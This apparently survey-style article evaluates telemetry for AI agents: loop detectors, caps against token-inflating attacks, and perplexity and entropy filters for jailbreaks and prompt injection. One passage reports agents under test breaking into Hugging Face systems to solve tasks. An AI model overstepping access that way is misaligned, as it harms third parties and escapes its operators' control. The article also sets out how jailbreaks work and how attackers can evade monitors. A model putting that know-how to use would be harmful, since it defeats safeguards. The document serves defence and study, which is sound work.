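Many agent frameworks detect such loops with simple rules that compare recent tool calls. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes rules for five patterns. The detector can stop an agent that gets the same result from the same action four times, or an error from the same action three times. It also detects two actions that alternate for six cycles, three messages in a row without progress, and repeated errors from a conversation too long for the model.

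Gemini CLI also has loop detection on by default, but it sets no default limit on the number of turns in a session. According to koda-core's *loop_guard.rs*, source code from another project that copies Gemini CLI's approach, Gemini CLI first prompts the model to take a step back if the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments five times in a row. It stops the run only if it detects a loop a second time. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation of another agent framework, gives a threshold of three calls.

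*Tool-loop detection*, from the open-source agent project OpenClaw, describes a detector that waits longer before acting. It keeps a history of 30 tool calls, issues a warning after 10 repeats and blocks the agent after 20 if the results are also identical. The detector is off by default. OpenClaw recommends turning it on for smaller models and says flagship models rarely need it.

| Detector | Repeats before it acts | Compares results | On by default |
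|---|---|---|---|
| Vstorm | 3 | No | Yes |
| OpenHands | 4 (3 for errors) | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | 5 | No | Yes |
| OpenClaw | 10 for a warning, 20 for a block | For the block | No |

These differences matter when an agent has a good reason to repeat itself. Suppose an agent starts a ten-minute build and checks on it every 30 seconds, each time receiving the reply "still running". Vstorm's rule would go off at the third check, OpenHands' at the fourth and Gemini CLI's at the fifth, all less than three minutes into the build. OpenClaw would warn at the tenth check and block the agent at the twentieth, just as the build finishes. If the reply included a rising percentage, OpenHands would not raise an alarm and OpenClaw would only warn. Vstorm and Gemini CLI would still treat the checks as a loop because they ignore the results.

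In *Doom-Loop Detection*, OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, explains that developers can avoid such false alarms by defining which parts of a call must match and by relaxing the rule for tools whose repeated calls are harmless. Developers could also give the agent a tool that waits for the build to finish, so that one call replaces twenty. OpenRouter leaves loop detection off by default.

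Repeated test runs are a smaller problem for rules that require consecutive calls, because a healthy agent edits the code between tests. Rules that count calls within a window can have more trouble telling healthy agents from stuck ones. The coding agent Crush, in *loop_detection.go*, checks whether the same tool interaction occurs more than five times in the last ten steps. An agent that alternates between editing code and running the same failing test runs the test five times in ten steps, one short of triggering the rule. But an agent stuck alternating between two useless calls also makes each call five times, so the rule misses it.

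In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user whose agent kept stopping was told that loop detection can raise false alarms during long tasks with many changes. Neither thread gives a false-alarm rate.

Strict matching also misses loops where a detail changes each time. A test report that includes its own running time is never identical twice, so OpenClaw ignores durations and process numbers when it compares the results of commands. OpenHands compares the agent's stated reasoning as well as the action, so an agent that repeats a useless command but explains it in new words each time could go undetected. An agent that makes small changes to a search query each time also avoids any rule that requires identical arguments.

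Compaction, which shortens a long conversation, can also keep a loop going. The agent fills the conversation with repeated calls, the harness condenses it, and the agent starts the same loop again. On a token chart, input would rise and fall in a regular pattern without reaching an unusual level. OpenClaw has a separate guard for this case, on by default, that stops the run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times right after compaction.

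### How much does stopping a loop save?

Dubey tested an automatic cut-off on five runs in which the agent fell into a deliberately created loop. All five ended at 10 steps, compared with 30 without the cut-off. If the first call uses 5,000 input tokens and each later call uses 1,000 more than the one before, 10 steps use 95,000 input tokens and 30 steps use 585,000. The cut-off would then save about 84% of the input tokens, compared with 67% of the steps. Five runs with one type of trap don't show how the cut-off would perform on other loops.

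Stopping the run didn't complete the task. Dubey also tried returning the agent to an earlier step, but the loops continued because the tool was broken and returned the same bad result again.

If an agent loops because of its model rather than a faulty tool, a stronger model might help. Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B's unfinished response to a mathematics problem, from just before it entered a loop, and had QwQ-32B continue it. The larger model avoided the loop and made substantial progress. OpenRouter offers a similar option for agents, in which a stronger model takes over for one turn after the detector finds a loop. The evidence for this approach is thin because the experiment used only one problem.

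Loop detection is also useful before an agent goes into service. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built to investigate failed tests at a maker of network equipment. During development, the team watched live records of the agents' work to find repeated tool calls and runs that made no progress towards a report.

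### When an outsider drives up token use

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) calls excessive resource use "unbounded consumption" and ranks it sixth in the 2026 edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The entry grew out of an older one on denial of service, in which attackers overload a system until it fails. The 2025 edition added denial of wallet, in which attackers run up the victim's computing bill, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on denial of wallet, cites Sajjad Khan's catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets, but it is unclear how often this happens.

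Reasoning models are vulnerable because they already tend to write more than they need to. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum as simple as 2 + 3. Attackers can make this worse by tampering with a model's training or with the documents it retrieves. The extra usage would appear mainly as output and reasoning tokens, while the final answer could look normal.

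An attack on an agent can spread the extra token usage over many steps. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious tool server that leads an agent into long chains of calls but still lets it complete the task. Across six models, the attack multiplied the cost per query by up to 658 and produced runs of more than 60,000 tokens. A limit on the tokens in each response doesn't prevent this, because no single response has to be unusually long.

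A limit on the whole run can also fail. A run of 60,000 tokens is very large for a simple query but small for a coding agent, since Claude Code's successful repairs in the previous section averaged about 3.8 million tokens. A single cap of 500,000 tokens for all tasks would miss the attack, but a separate baseline for simple queries would make it obvious.

*SkillBloat* (2026) examines malicious skills, which are packages of instructions that users install in coding agents. The most effective attacks increased token use by 5.4 to 10.2 times on average, depending on the agent and model, and by 75.9 times in the most extreme case. For one very simple task, the cost of running Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

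Many of these runs would stay under a cap of five times the average. In the log-normal example used earlier, the median run uses 20,000 tokens and the average is 33,000, so the cap is about 165,000. An attack that multiplied the median run's tokens by 5.4 would bring the total to 108,000, which is under the cap. With a multiplier of 10.2, the run would need about 200,000 tokens, so the harness would stop it at the cap.

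*SkillBloat* also tests a limit on output, which reduced the extra token use but sometimes kept the agent from completing its task. A limit alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it could help an attacker who wants to disrupt the agent's work.

Stolen API credentials require a different check. A thief can send requests straight to the provider, bypassing the operator's harness and its loop rules and caps. The harness's token counts look normal while the provider's total for the account rises, so operators can detect the theft by comparing the two. If the provider bills for 500 million tokens and the harness has recorded 330 million, the other 170 million came from somewhere else. This comparison can reveal theft too small to make the daily total look unusual. But each application needs its own key, because any other software using the same key would also create a gap.

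### When is a hard cap enough?

A hard cap is enough when the operator can afford the loss up to the cap and legitimate jobs stay well below it. Text loops usually meet both conditions. At GPT-6 Astra's price, a limit of 20,000 output tokens per response keeps the loss from one looping response to $1.

Limits on steps need more care because the input grows with each step. koda-core stops its main loop after 200 iterations unless the user extends the limit. Without compaction, if each step added 1,000 tokens to an initial 5,000, a run of 200 steps would use 20.9 million input tokens. That would cost $209 at Astra's list price, before any discount for cached text. koda-core also limits each helper agent to 20 iterations, but an agent that starts many helpers can still use far more tokens than one would expect from any single limit. A budget in tokens or money that covers the run and all its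 helpers is therefore safer than a limit on steps.

Per-run caps are least effective against a small increase spread over many runs. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day with the log-normal distribution above, and each run starts using 30% more tokens. The average rises from 33,000 to about 43,000 tokens. That is roughly 100 million extra tokens a day, or $1,000 if they are all input tokens at Astra's price. A cap of 500,000 tokens would stop only about 16 runs a day, up from 6.

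The change is much easier to see in the daily average. With a standard deviation of 43,000 tokens and 10,000 independent runs, the average normally varies by about 430 tokens from day to day. A rise of 10,000 tokens would be obvious, but the operator would still have to check whether users had started assigning harder tasks.

A budget for the whole account also limits the total loss, including loss from stolen credentials. But an attacker who uses up the budget can shut out legitimate users. Separate budgets for each user and application reduce this risk, though an attacker with many accounts could stay below each limit.

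A daily comparison can also miss slow growth. An increase of 1% a day doubles the bill in about 70 days, and a baseline that updates itself may rise along with usage. Comparing usage with a fixed past month would reveal the growth, but operators would have to change the reference month whenever their legitimate workload grew.

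## Can entropy or perplexity detect jailbreak attempts?

A well-trained model refuses a plain harmful request, so a jailbreak is worded to get around the model's safety training. (Malicious instructions can also reach an agent through a tool's result, but then the user is the victim rather than the attacker.) Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a role, some encode the request in a cipher that safety training barely covered, and some add a string of characters that a program has optimised to make the model comply.

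Perplexity filters catch most optimised attack strings but miss many jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Methods based on the model's uncertainty about its own response catch more kinds of attack. But there is little evidence that any of these signals can distinguish a jailbreak from a harmless question about a sensitive subject, and the most direct test of this gave poor results.

### Perplexity filters

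Perplexity filters were an early response to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix's tokens until the model is likely to start its answer by agreeing. The final suffix is usually gibberish, which has high perplexity because language models assign it a very low probability.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The filter uses a separate model and doesn't need probabilities from the model it protects, so operators could also use one with a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

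But some harmless prompts had a perplexity ten times as high as the attacks. Most were single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Users of a coding agent may well send only an error message or a file name, so a simple perplexity threshold could cause many false alarms there.

To reduce false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a full request and the suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. In testing, the classifier detected 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks. The published scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts, although those prompts came from the same collections as the training data. The classifier detected none of the 23 jailbreaks written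 by people, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, computed perplexity with the protected model. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests, so the filter lets all of those requests through and flags only unusual wording. With five open-weight models, it flagged at least 99% of prompts with GCG suffixes, but also an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, from 2.7% with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna.

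A second version of the filter checks ten tokens at a time, because a short suffix has little effect on the average of a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 4 bits, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 12 bits. The suffix raises the average for the whole prompt from 4 bits to only 4.8, and the perplexity from 16 to 28. A window of only suffix tokens has a perplexity of 4,096. Using windows raised the average false-alarm rate to 8.9%, probably because an ordinary prompt has many windows and any of them can cross the threshold.

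Jain and colleagues considered rejecting so many legitimate requests untenable, but suggested that operators could send flagged prompts to another check instead. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* extends perplexity detection by looking for individual suspicious tokens.

### Fluent jailbreaks

These results are from 2023 and apply mainly to gibberish suffixes. Many other attacks use readable text. The program AutoDAN, for example, evolves readable prompts by combining and altering earlier ones. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that prompts with low perplexity are less likely to be caught.

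Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on both kinds of attack. It caught 99% of GCG prompts aimed at Llama 2 and 75% of those aimed at Vicuna, but no AutoDAN prompts. It also caught every prompt from PAIR, another automated attack, which is surprising because a language model writes PAIR's prompts in fluent English.

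Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) report better results for perplexity on AutoDAN prompts in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 across six models. The two findings are compatible because AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, while the filter that caught no AutoDAN prompts used a single strict threshold that flagged at most 3.6% of harmless prompts.

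Perplexity did even worse on jailbreaks written in a cipher, with an AUROC of 0.01 to 0.03. These prompts follow a fixed template with worked examples, which makes them more predictable than ordinary text. A filter for high perplexity would therefore flag almost every harmless prompt before it flagged an attack. Operators could also flag unusually low perplexity, but many legitimate programs send agents templated prompts too. Attackers who know which signal a monitor uses can adapt their prompts to it.

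### The first tokens of the response

Other methods use the probabilities of the first tokens in the model's response. The model computes these anyway, so the check adds almost no computation, and it can stop a response before the user sees any of it.

With an ordinary prompt, the model usually has only one or two likely ways to begin its response. A jailbreak can split the probability between openings that comply and openings that refuse, which raises the entropy.

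Candogan and colleagues found higher entropy at the first token for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts, but their method uses more information. It takes the surprisal of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions and gives these 250 numbers to a classifier trained on labelled examples of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. For the GPT models, only the top five tokens were available, so the method used the first 25 positions.

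| Model | GCG prompts detected | AutoDAN prompts detected | False alarms on everyday instructions | False alarms on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 100% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 99% | 96% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 98% | 13% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | Not tested | 16.5% | 10.8% |

The test included only attacks that a second model had classified as successful after checking the target model's responses. This is a strength, because a jailbreak that the target model refuses does little harm. The results for GPT-4 are less certain than the others because they come from just 40 attacks.

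The strong results for Llama 2 don't carry over to other models. The false-alarm rates of 8% to 17% are also high for such easy prompts, which include requests for recipes and questions about reptiles. Such rates would be a serious problem for an operator whose users rarely attempt a jailbreak. The amount of training data also matters. With one example of each type of attack, the method still detected 97% of jailbreaks against Llama 2. Against Vicuna, it detected only 76% and raised false alarms on 23% of harmless prompts.

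Chen and colleagues use the probability of the most likely first token, where a low value suggests a jailbreak. On its own, this signal can point in the wrong direction. For AutoDAN prompts aimed at Vicuna 13B, its AUROC was 0.05, so the probability was higher after the jailbreak than after the harmless prompt in 95% of pairs. A very effective attack could cause this by making a compliant first token highly likely.

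They therefore placed a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt, which raised the model's confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. They also recalculated the probabilities at a temperature chosen on training data. Temperature can change which of two prompts gets the higher confidence. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses the order.

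The table gives the range of AUROC across six open-weight models. Both columns include the temperature adjustment.

| Attack | Confidence without the instruction | Confidence with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.05 to 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| Handwritten, pits the request against safety training | 0.43 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Handwritten, uses a format that safety training didn't cover | 0.49 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
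| Cipher | 0.30 to 0.98 | 0.82 to 0.99 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction. For AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna 7B, the instruction alone raised AUROC from 0.16 to 0.79, while the temperature adjustment alone raised it only to 0.17. The method increased processing time by about half a percent. But it changes the model's input, so operators would have to check that their agents still work as intended.

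Neither paper tested harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. Candogan and colleagues measured false alarms on everyday instructions and factual questions, and Chen and colleagues compared jailbreaks with general chat, reasoning problems and reading-comprehension questions. A legitimate question about dangerous chemicals might well produce the uncertainty between answering and refusing that these methods detect. The false-alarm rate on sensitive questions could therefore be much higher than the figures above.

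It is also unclear whether the methods would work with current agents. The tests used older chat models, which answer immediately. A reasoning model's first tokens are part of its reasoning, and a decision to refuse may come much later. Developers can't get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra at all, as explained in the first section.

### Entropy inside the model

In the June 2026 preprint *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues looked for signs of a jailbreak in how a model processes the prompt, before it writes a response. They tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

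These models pass each token through 28 to 36 layers, and normally only the last layer's result is converted into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, as if the layers after it didn't exist:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here h is the internal state of layer ℓ at token t. The matrix W_U converts this state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Nikolenko and colleagues computed the entropy of these probabilities at each token of the prompt for eight layers spread evenly through the model, which gave eight sequences of entropy values per prompt.

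They then compared summarising a sequence by its level of entropy, such as the average or maximum, with summarising it by the trend in entropy from the start of the prompt to the end. One measure of the trend is monotonicity, the share of changes between neighbouring tokens that go in a given direction. Another is Kendall's τ, which compares the entropy at every pair of positions.

Suppose entropy at five tokens is 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. Three of the four changes are decreases, so downward monotonicity is 0.75. Of the ten pairs, nine decrease and one increases, so τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

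Monitoring entropy doesn't require training a classifier, but an operator has to know whether a rise or a fall indicates harm. Entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts with Llama and Qwen and to rise with Gemma. The operator would therefore need labelled examples for each model.

Nikolenko and colleagues compared three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of ordinary harmless prompts, then with a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the mean AUROC for each trend measure at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

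| Measure and harmless prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, ordinary prompts | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, ordinary prompts | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity, look-alikes | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Kendall's τ, look-alikes | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

The trend is a strong signal with ordinary prompts. Average entropy at the same layer was less consistent. Its AUROC for distinguishing one harmless set from one harmful set was 0.89 with Qwen, 0.67 with Llama and 0.62 with Gemma.

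The trend is weaker at the last layer, where the AUROC for monotonicity was about 0.87 with Llama, 0.93 with Qwen and 0.57 with Gemma. An API could expose probabilities only from that layer, so customers of closed models couldn't use the strongest version of the signal.

However, average entropy detected jailbreak attempts better at the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen, but only 0.64 for Gemma. For Llama and Qwen, this simple average did nearly as well as the trend from the inner layers. These AUROCs may be somewhat too high, because no legible value in the paper's detailed results is below 0.5, which suggests that each comparison was scored in whichever direction worked better. A monitor in use would have to choose one direction in advance. It would also need probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which OpenAI's log-probabilities for the model's messages don't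 provide.

### Does the trend indicate a jailbreak?

The harmful prompts in this experiment were mostly plain harmful requests, without the wording that makes a jailbreak work. Nikolenko and colleagues also didn't check whether the prompts led to harmful responses. Their Llama and Gemma models were base versions, which haven't been trained to act as assistants and refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak had little safety training to overcome. The results are therefore better evidence about harmful requests than about attempts to get around a refusal.

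Even for harmful requests, the trend may have little to do with harm. The look-alikes are harmless JailbreakBench prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. With these as the harmless set, monotonicity did worse than guessing on average with all three models.

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts. But complete overlap would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and the AUROC for StrongREJECT, one of the harmful sets, was 0.09 with Llama and 0.12 with Qwen. This means that in about nine out of ten pairs of one harmless prompt and one StrongREJECT prompt, the harmless prompt showed the supposedly harmful trend more strongly. This suggests that the signal depends on some difference between the sets other than harmfulness.

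Prompt length could be that difference. A model has little context at the start of a prompt, so its entropy may fall over the first few tokens and then fluctuate. Suppose entropy falls in each of the first eight changes and afterwards rises as often as it falls. A short prompt with ten changes would have a monotonicity of 0.9, and a long one with 100 changes would have 0.54. Short harmful requests would then stand out from longer harmless prompts even if the model had no information about harm. The prompts' subject or sentence structure could also matter. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length and topic to future work.

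The quoted look-alikes are all single short sentences, as are most requests in AdvBench. Length could therefore explain why the AUROC for AdvBench against the look-alikes was close to 0.5 with all three models, but it doesn't easily explain why entropy tends to rise with Gemma. A better test would compare successful jailbreaks with harmless prompts of the same length and on the same subjects.

Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the failure on look-alikes doesn't mean more false alarms in typical use, because most people send routine requests. Whether this holds depends on who uses the agent. Staff at a hospital, a law firm or a computer security company may ask about poisons, crimes or phishing emails every day, and a monitor that flagged such questions would be little use to them.

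### Using entropy to steer a response

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) uses entropy to change the model's response while the model is writing it. TERM doesn't classify the prompt as a jailbreak or raise an alarm.

It uses attention entropy, which is different from the predictive entropy of the next token. It measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the earlier tokens, on a scale from 0, if a single token gets all the weight, to 1, if every token gets the same amount. Some harmless prompts naturally lead to broad attention, so TERM compares the response with the prompt that produced it:

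$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$$

H_t is the average attention entropy over the most recent tokens, H_base is the average near the end of the prompt, and δ is an allowance for small increases. TERM adjusts this difference for its usual size, converts it to a value η between 0 and 1, and updates a running average:

$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t$$

As with CUSUM, a lasting deviation has more effect than a brief one. Unlike in CUSUM, older values gradually fade, at a rate set by ρ. The running average then determines a multiplier for the change that one layer makes to the model's internal state:

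$$\omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1-\beta C_t)$$

The constant β sets the strength of the intervention. If C is near zero, the multiplier is near 1 and the layer works almost normally. As C rises, the layer's contribution shrinks, then reverses once the multiplier becomes negative. With β = 2, for example, a C of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 0.8 and a C of 0.7 gives −0.4.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven kinds of jailbreak and on two sets of harmless prompts about sensitive topics. The table includes their three main models and two newer ones.

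| Model | Jailbreaks resisted, without and with TERM | Harmless prompts refused, without and with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38%, 97% | 5.6%, 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41%, 98% | 5.0%, 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30%, 89% | 13.7%, 6.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73%, 79% | 2.9%, 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 95%, 96% | 7.8%, 7.7% |

The results for the first three models are impressive, especially because they also refused fewer harmless prompts. The benefit is much smaller for the last two, which resisted most of the attacks even without TERM, and Qwen3 14B refused more than twice as many harmless prompts with TERM as without it.

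A high defence rate doesn't show that attention entropy can detect jailbreaks, because TERM also adjusts responses to harmless prompts and the outcome depends on how the adjustment affects each response. Llama 3.1 refused 78% of the harmless prompts without the comparison to the prompt, and 83% without the running average. Dang and colleagues note that harmless responses can also cause lasting deviations, so a high C doesn't mean a request is harmful.

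In the comparison used to choose which layer to monitor, attention entropy separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC close to 1.0. But the harmless prompts were school mathematics problems, which differ from harmful requests in many ways besides harmfulness, so the result is no evidence that attention entropy could tell harmful requests from sensitive but legitimate questions.

TERM is fast enough for practical use, since Llama 3.1 kept 94% of its normal speed with it. But TERM requires access to the model's internal layers, so operators can't add it to a closed model. They would also need a separate monitor to find out who is attempting jailbreaks. Dang and colleagues leave attacks spread over several turns to future work, though these are a particular concern for agents that hold long conversations.

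## Can these signals detect data theft or a hijacked agent?

Token counts and model uncertainty are weak signals of data theft. A short secret is too small to change them noticeably, and a large file can leave the system without passing through the model. In two incidents that companies documented in detail, the first alarms came from firewalls, security logs and a service failure.

### How an agent comes to leak data

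The most studied cause is indirect prompt injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) defines this as an attack in which someone places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. For example, a web page might include a line telling an email assistant to forward the user's contacts. The attack works because the harness adds tool results to the model's prompt. This gives outsiders a channel to the model, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that neither the operator nor the user controls it.

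Excessive permissions increase the damage a hijacked agent can do. An agent that only summarises web pages can't leak a payroll file if it has no access to the file, even if a page contains instructions to leak it.

An agent can also take data without an attacker directing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions can't prevent this, because the agent's motive comes from its task.

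### What a leak changes in the telemetry

Suppose an agent adds a 40-character access key to a web request it would have made anyway. The key is perhaps 30 tokens long. If the harness sends those tokens back to the model in ten later steps, the run uses about 300 more input tokens. The 20-step run in the first section used 290,000, so the increase is 0.1%. If the leak takes an extra step, the 21st call adds 25,000 input tokens, or 9%. That is still small compared with the twofold difference typical between runs on the same coding task.

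Copying a lot of text through the model is much easier to detect. At four characters per token, a megabyte of text takes 250,000 output tokens, which would cost $12.50 at GPT-6 Astra's list price. But an agent with a command line can transfer a file of any size with one short command. OpenAI reports that one agent downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes during the July incident. As text, that would be roughly 180 million tokens, so the file almost certainly didn't pass through the model. Another agent read only ten protected rows of a data set, which would hardly register in token consumption or network traffic.

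| How the data leave | Output tokens | Tool calls | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short secret in an ordinary call | About 30 more | No change | Almost no change |
| A megabyte of text written out by the model | About 250,000 more | Probably several more | About a megabyte more |
| A large file sent by a command | A few dozen more | One or a few more | The full size of the file |
| Many small pieces | A small increase per call | Many more | A small increase per call |

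Token counts can reveal very small additions if the operator knows exactly what the count should be. *AgentProv* (2026) tested whether companies hosting open models add hidden instructions to their customers' requests. The researchers compared the number of input tokens each service reported with their own count for the same messages. Nine services consistently reported between 1 and 25 tokens too many, though a single extra token could be a formatting quirk. This method doesn't work for instructions planted in a web page, because the operator doesn't know how long the page should be.

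### Character entropy in data-loss prevention

Data-loss prevention software inspects outgoing messages and files for material that shouldn't leave an organisation. It can look for known formats, such as credit card numbers, but many keys and encoded files have no fixed format. Character entropy helps find them because their characters occur with more equal frequency than those in ordinary text.

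The phrase "meeting at three" has 16 characters. The letter e appears four times, t three times and the space twice, while seven other letters appear once each. Its character entropy is therefore

$$\frac{4}{16}\log_2\frac{16}{4}+\frac{3}{16}\log_2\frac{16}{3}+\frac{2}{16}\log_2\frac{16}{2}+7\cdot\frac{1}{16}\log_2 16 = 3.08 \text{ bits}$$

The table compares it with three other invented strings of the same length.

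| String | What it is | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| meeting at three | Ordinary text | 3.08 |
| sunshinesunshine | A weak password | 2.50 |
| q7Zr2LmX9vTbq4Kd | A random access key | 3.88 |
| Hn5cYw8RjE3sHt6P | A harmless session identifier | 3.88 |

A threshold of 3.5 bits would flag the key, but it would also flag the identifier and miss the password. No other threshold would separate the key from the identifier, because both are random strings of letters and digits. Longer strings are easier to distinguish from ordinary text, but not from each other. Compressed files look almost as random as encrypted ones, and coding agents constantly handle hashes, the long hexadecimal strings that identify versions of files. An operator could exempt known identifiers and destinations, but this might also exempt a real leak.

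Software calculates character entropy from the finished text, so it works with any model, including closed ones. It does not measure the model's uncertainty. Dubey's extended monitor includes a related check for unusual characters, but uses it with other measurements to detect corrupted content in tool results.

### What Dubey's monitor caught on ATBench

Dubey ran the most direct test of telemetry on unsafe agents, using ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. The test covered the 604 runs with at least four steps. The monitor predicts each step's measurements and adds up its prediction errors. It reached an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of the unsafe runs.

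| Type of failure | Share of runs detected |
|---|---|
| Actions with more privileges than necessary | 51% |
| Tool results that the agent didn't validate | 47% |
| Inaccurate information | 4% |

The monitor is therefore much better at detecting unusual actions than false statements. Of these categories, actions with excessive privileges is the closest to data theft, but it also includes misuse in which no data leave the system. Dubey gives no false-alarm rate for this result, and the AUROC implies only that it was below about 32%. ATBench labels whole runs without marking where they went wrong, so it is unknown whether the alarms came before the harm.

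A simpler detector, which measures how unusual the change from one step to the next is, had an AUROC of 0.457 on the same runs, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Averaging its score with the monitor's also gave results below 0.5. Performance therefore depended heavily on the choice of detector, even though both used telemetry. The result is also not evidence that token-level uncertainty helps, because surprisal added nothing in Dubey's other tests.

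### Perplexity and entropy under indirect prompt injection

Few studies measure these signals in hijacked agents, and even fewer report false alarms. Research on agent security has concentrated on other questions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defences. Only four of the papers (4.7%) covered weaknesses in how agents act, such as misuse of tools.

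A perplexity filter could in principle check each page or file before the agent reads it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 154.1 for 100 malicious documents and 46.6 for 100 clean ones, but also that attackers can easily defeat the filter. The averages also don't show how many clean documents a threshold would flag. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of more than 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 known phrases. The researchers didn't use perplexity because they thought it would take too much computation. This is less of a problem for an agent, which reads far fewer pages.

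An agent's uncertainty might rise when planted instructions conflict with the operator's. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) measures this uncertainty with the average log-probability and entropy of the tokens in a hijacked agent's malicious tool call. However, the researchers calculate both only for successful attacks, so they can't show how well entropy separates malicious calls from harmless ones. Successful attacks may also be the ones that the model follows with little uncertainty, which would keep entropy low.

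Token counts can perform better in tests than in use. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* explains that in standard tests, researchers compare the moment after an agent reads planted text with other moments in the same run. These moments also differ in how much text the agent has just read. Suppose every planted instruction arrives in a 3,000-token page and most other tool results have 200 tokens. A monitor that only counted input tokens would score very well, but in use it would flag every long page. A fair test needs harmless tool results that are as long as the ones with planted text and arrive at the same point in a run.

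Classifiers trained to recognise planted instructions can raise many false alarms on tool results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests them on harmless results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, and from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. One classifier, ProtectAI v2, flags only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool results and 67% of τ-bench's. On AgentDojo, that would be enough to stop 69% of tasks. By comparison, *PVDetector* (2026) tunes its detectors to raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless queries. Some classifiers do far better than ProtectAI v2. Horizon-Labs, for example, flags none of AgentDojo's results and 0.7% of τ-bench's, although a low false-alarm rate is only useful if the classifier also catches attacks. These results show that tests on ordinary prose can be misleading, so an operator who sets a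 perplexity threshold on web pages should test it on structured tool results too.

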